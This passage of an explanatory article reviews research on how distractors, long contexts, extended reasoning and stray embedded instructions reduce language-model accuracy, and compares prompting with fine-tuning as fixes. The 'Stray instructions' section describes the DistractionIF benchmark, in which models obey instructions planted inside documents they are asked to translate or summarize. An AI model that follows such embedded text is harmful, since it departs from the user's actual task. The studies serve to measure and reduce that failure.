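The share of the loss recovered can be calculated with any confidence only for the DeepSeek model, because only its figures match. Lookalike text lowered its score by 21.7 points. The prompt recovered 29 percent of this loss, ordinary reinforcement learning 60 percent, and RARE 72 percent. Part of the recovery may be general improvement, because training with RARE also raised scores on questions without distractors.

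The training seems to have carried over to longer material. The reinforcement learning runs limited prompts to 4,096 tokens, while most of the test distractors were at least three times that long. A model evidently doesn't need to practice with noise of every length to get better at handling it. This is some evidence that what a model needs doesn't grow steeply with the length of the noise, though it concerns training rather than prompts.

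### When the added context is the distraction

A long prompt can lower accuracy even if its contents are harmless. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested this on 18 models, mostly by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking about it. One question was about the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the hidden answer was to write every week. The distractors were similar sentences, such as one in which a college *professor* recommends writing every day.

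A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these drops grew as the surrounding text got longer. The question and the hidden sentence stayed the same as the text grew, so harder questions can't explain the effect of length. Claude models tended to say that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one confidently.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories, using either a full prompt that averaged about 113,000 tokens or one with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model did better with the shorter prompt. Letting models reason first narrowed the gap for some but did not close it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates of two events, although it did.

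The focused prompts show how much a perfect filter could achieve, but they are not a simple fix, because Chroma relied on labels that marked the relevant parts of each history and made further adjustments by hand. Its report does not test any warning or filtering prompt. Chroma recommends context engineering, and has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells retrieval software.

These results complicate Farajtabar's reply to the OpenAI researcher. If complex distractions did require exponentially more context, the added context would itself reduce accuracy. Useful examples differ from irrelevant text, and a few hundred tokens of advice would probably do little harm. But with thousands of examples, accuracy might stop improving well before the prompt reached the model's length limit.

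A model's own output also becomes part of its context. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had solved others before it. The leading commercial models were less affected.

Accuracy fell even though the prompt in this experiment told models that the problems were "completely unrelated", which is close to an instruction fix. The experiment had no comparison without those words, so they may still have helped a little. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its limit of 128,000 tokens, so some failures may have happened because the model ran out of tokens.

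The researchers measured attention in some of the smaller models and found that, while solving the last problem, the middle and later layers devoted 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier ones. This fits their explanation that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning, but doesn't prove it, because a model could attend to old text without being misled by it. They propose building models that can clear finished work from their context. A user can get much of the same effect by asking each question in a new conversation.

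### When a model thinks for too long

Reasoning models resist simple distractors better than older models, but more reasoning is not always better. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked trivial questions, whose answer is always two, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. For example, someone has a cat and a dog, there is a 46 percent probability that the animals have certain weights, and the question is how many animals there are.

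With little or no reasoning, models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent, or to about 80 percent when the distractors were computer code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractor and tried to find a use for it.

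Long reasoning may sometimes be a result of confusion rather than its cause. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason about questions with five distractors, its accuracy fell from about 70 percent with its shortest reasoning to about 30 percent with its longest. The drop disappeared when the prompt specified how much to reason. Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both cases, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

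Turning reasoning off is a very easy fix for these questions, but it would be a poor general rule, because harder problems need reasoning and a user would have to know in advance which kind of problem they had. Gema and colleagues also found that models remained accurate on GSM-IC however long they reasoned. They varied the instructions about reasoning length but not whether the prompt warned about irrelevant information.

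Worked examples did help with one task, in which models had to predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. Without examples, longer reasoning led Opus 4 to give more weight to sleep and stress. Adding examples of 8 or 16 students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this and improved every model's predictions.

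The examples had not helped in this way on GSM-NoOp, probably because its problems, like the one about kiwis, already contain everything needed to solve them. In the grades task, the examples supplied missing information, because a model cannot know how a particular group's grades depend on sleep until it sees some data.

### Stray instructions

Irrelevant text can also look like a request. A document might contain an editor's note to revise a paragraph, or a leftover line from a website saying "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ignore such lines while translating, polishing or summarizing the document. Each text in its benchmark, DistractionIF, contains three stray instructions, and a model passes only if it does the task properly and follows none of them.

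In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models did worse when they answered without reasoning first. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0 percent of the cases, and the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6 percent. Su and colleagues think larger models read too much into a document, treating incidental remarks as requirements. Reasoning first usually hurt the models that use their whole network for every token, but it helped all three that use only part of it.

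The order of the text mattered too. The researchers presented the same material in three ways, and then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new cases.

| Where the task appears | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the document | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| In a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| In the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |

Sending the document first and the task in a separate message raised the pass rate by 9.4 points without any training. Training raised it by 12 points when the document and task were in one message, but by only 2.9 when they were already separate. A user who pastes a document into a chat can therefore get most of the benefit of training by sending the task separately, but training is clearly better for a developer who puts the task in the system prompt. Su and colleagues present sending the document and task separately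 as a test condition and do not discuss it as a fix.

After training, the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, scoring less than a point higher on two standard tests. However, the same procedure generated the training and test cases, and the reward used the same criteria as the test, so the gain from training might be smaller on real documents.

Some evidence also suggests that the models could already distinguish good responses from bad ones. Su and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to a correct response and to one that followed the stray instructions. Every model they checked assigned the correct response a higher probability, although the margin shrank as models got larger. Training widened the margin only slightly in Qwen3-8B. This supports the OpenAI researcher's view that models have the ability but don't always use it. However, different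 models wrote the two sets of responses, so differences in style could have affected the comparison.

### What does training cost?

Fine-tuning on word problems with distracting information tests more directly whether training can do what the prompt could not. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) introduced a set of such problems called PROBLEMATHIC. In one, a store has 600 bags of dog food and 327 of cat food, some weights are given, and the question is how many more bags of dog food there are. The answer is 273, and the weights are irrelevant. The training solutions identify the irrelevant quantities before calculating, much as a model is meant to do with a filtering prompt.

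The researchers fine-tuned three small models on these problems and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on ordinary ones. The paper reports that training on distractors improved performance by about 8 percent on average. Its table shows an average gain of 7.1 percentage points on both the simple and the complex problems. On the simple set, two models gained 8.2 and 14.8 points, and the third lost 1.6. The test sets have only 60 and 73 problems by the paper's count, so 7 points is about four or five problems.

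Mixing ordinary problems into the training data removed most of the benefit, leaving gains of 1.8 points on the simple set and almost nothing on the complex one. This is a concern because users give models both kinds of problem. However, the models trained only on problems with distractors did no worse on ordinary problems overall. They also improved by about 9 points on distracting versions of problems from a different collection, so they had learned more than the particular problems in the training set. This is more encouraging than Apple's result, where training a model on problems with one added clause did not help it on problems with two.

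A single worked example did about as well as fine-tuning on the simple problems. Averaged over nine other models, most of them much larger, it raised accuracy on distracting problems by 8.8 points. It also raised accuracy on ordinary simple problems by 4.9 points, so only part of the gain had to do with distractors. On the complex distracting problems, the example added 3.5 points, half as much as fine-tuning.

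Training costs more up front than prompting but can be cheaper to use. PROBLEMATHIC used eight graphics processors and fewer than 2,000 training problems. NoisyBench, by Lee and colleagues, used 16 processors of a more powerful type. Neither paper reports how long training took, but a rough cost comparison is possible. Suppose that 16 processors run for a day at $2 an hour each, for a total of $768, and that it costs $1 for a model to read a million tokens.

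A 20-token warning would then cost $0.00002 per question, so it would take 38 million questions to match the cost of training. A filtering prompt that makes the model read 12,000 tokens of documents a second time would cost 1.2 cents per question and match it after 64,000 questions. The cost of writing the filtered text would lower that number. A company with many users might therefore save money by training its model instead of using a filter. Training could hardly save anything compared with a warning, but nobody has tested whether a warning works on NoisyBench.

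These figures don't include the work of creating the training data or the risk of making the model worse. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score with lookalike text by more than 16 points, and whoever trains a model has to check for similar damage on every task that matters. A bad prompt is much easier to undo. Training also requires access to the model's weights or a service that allows fine-tuning, so most people who use a commercial chatbot can change only the prompt.
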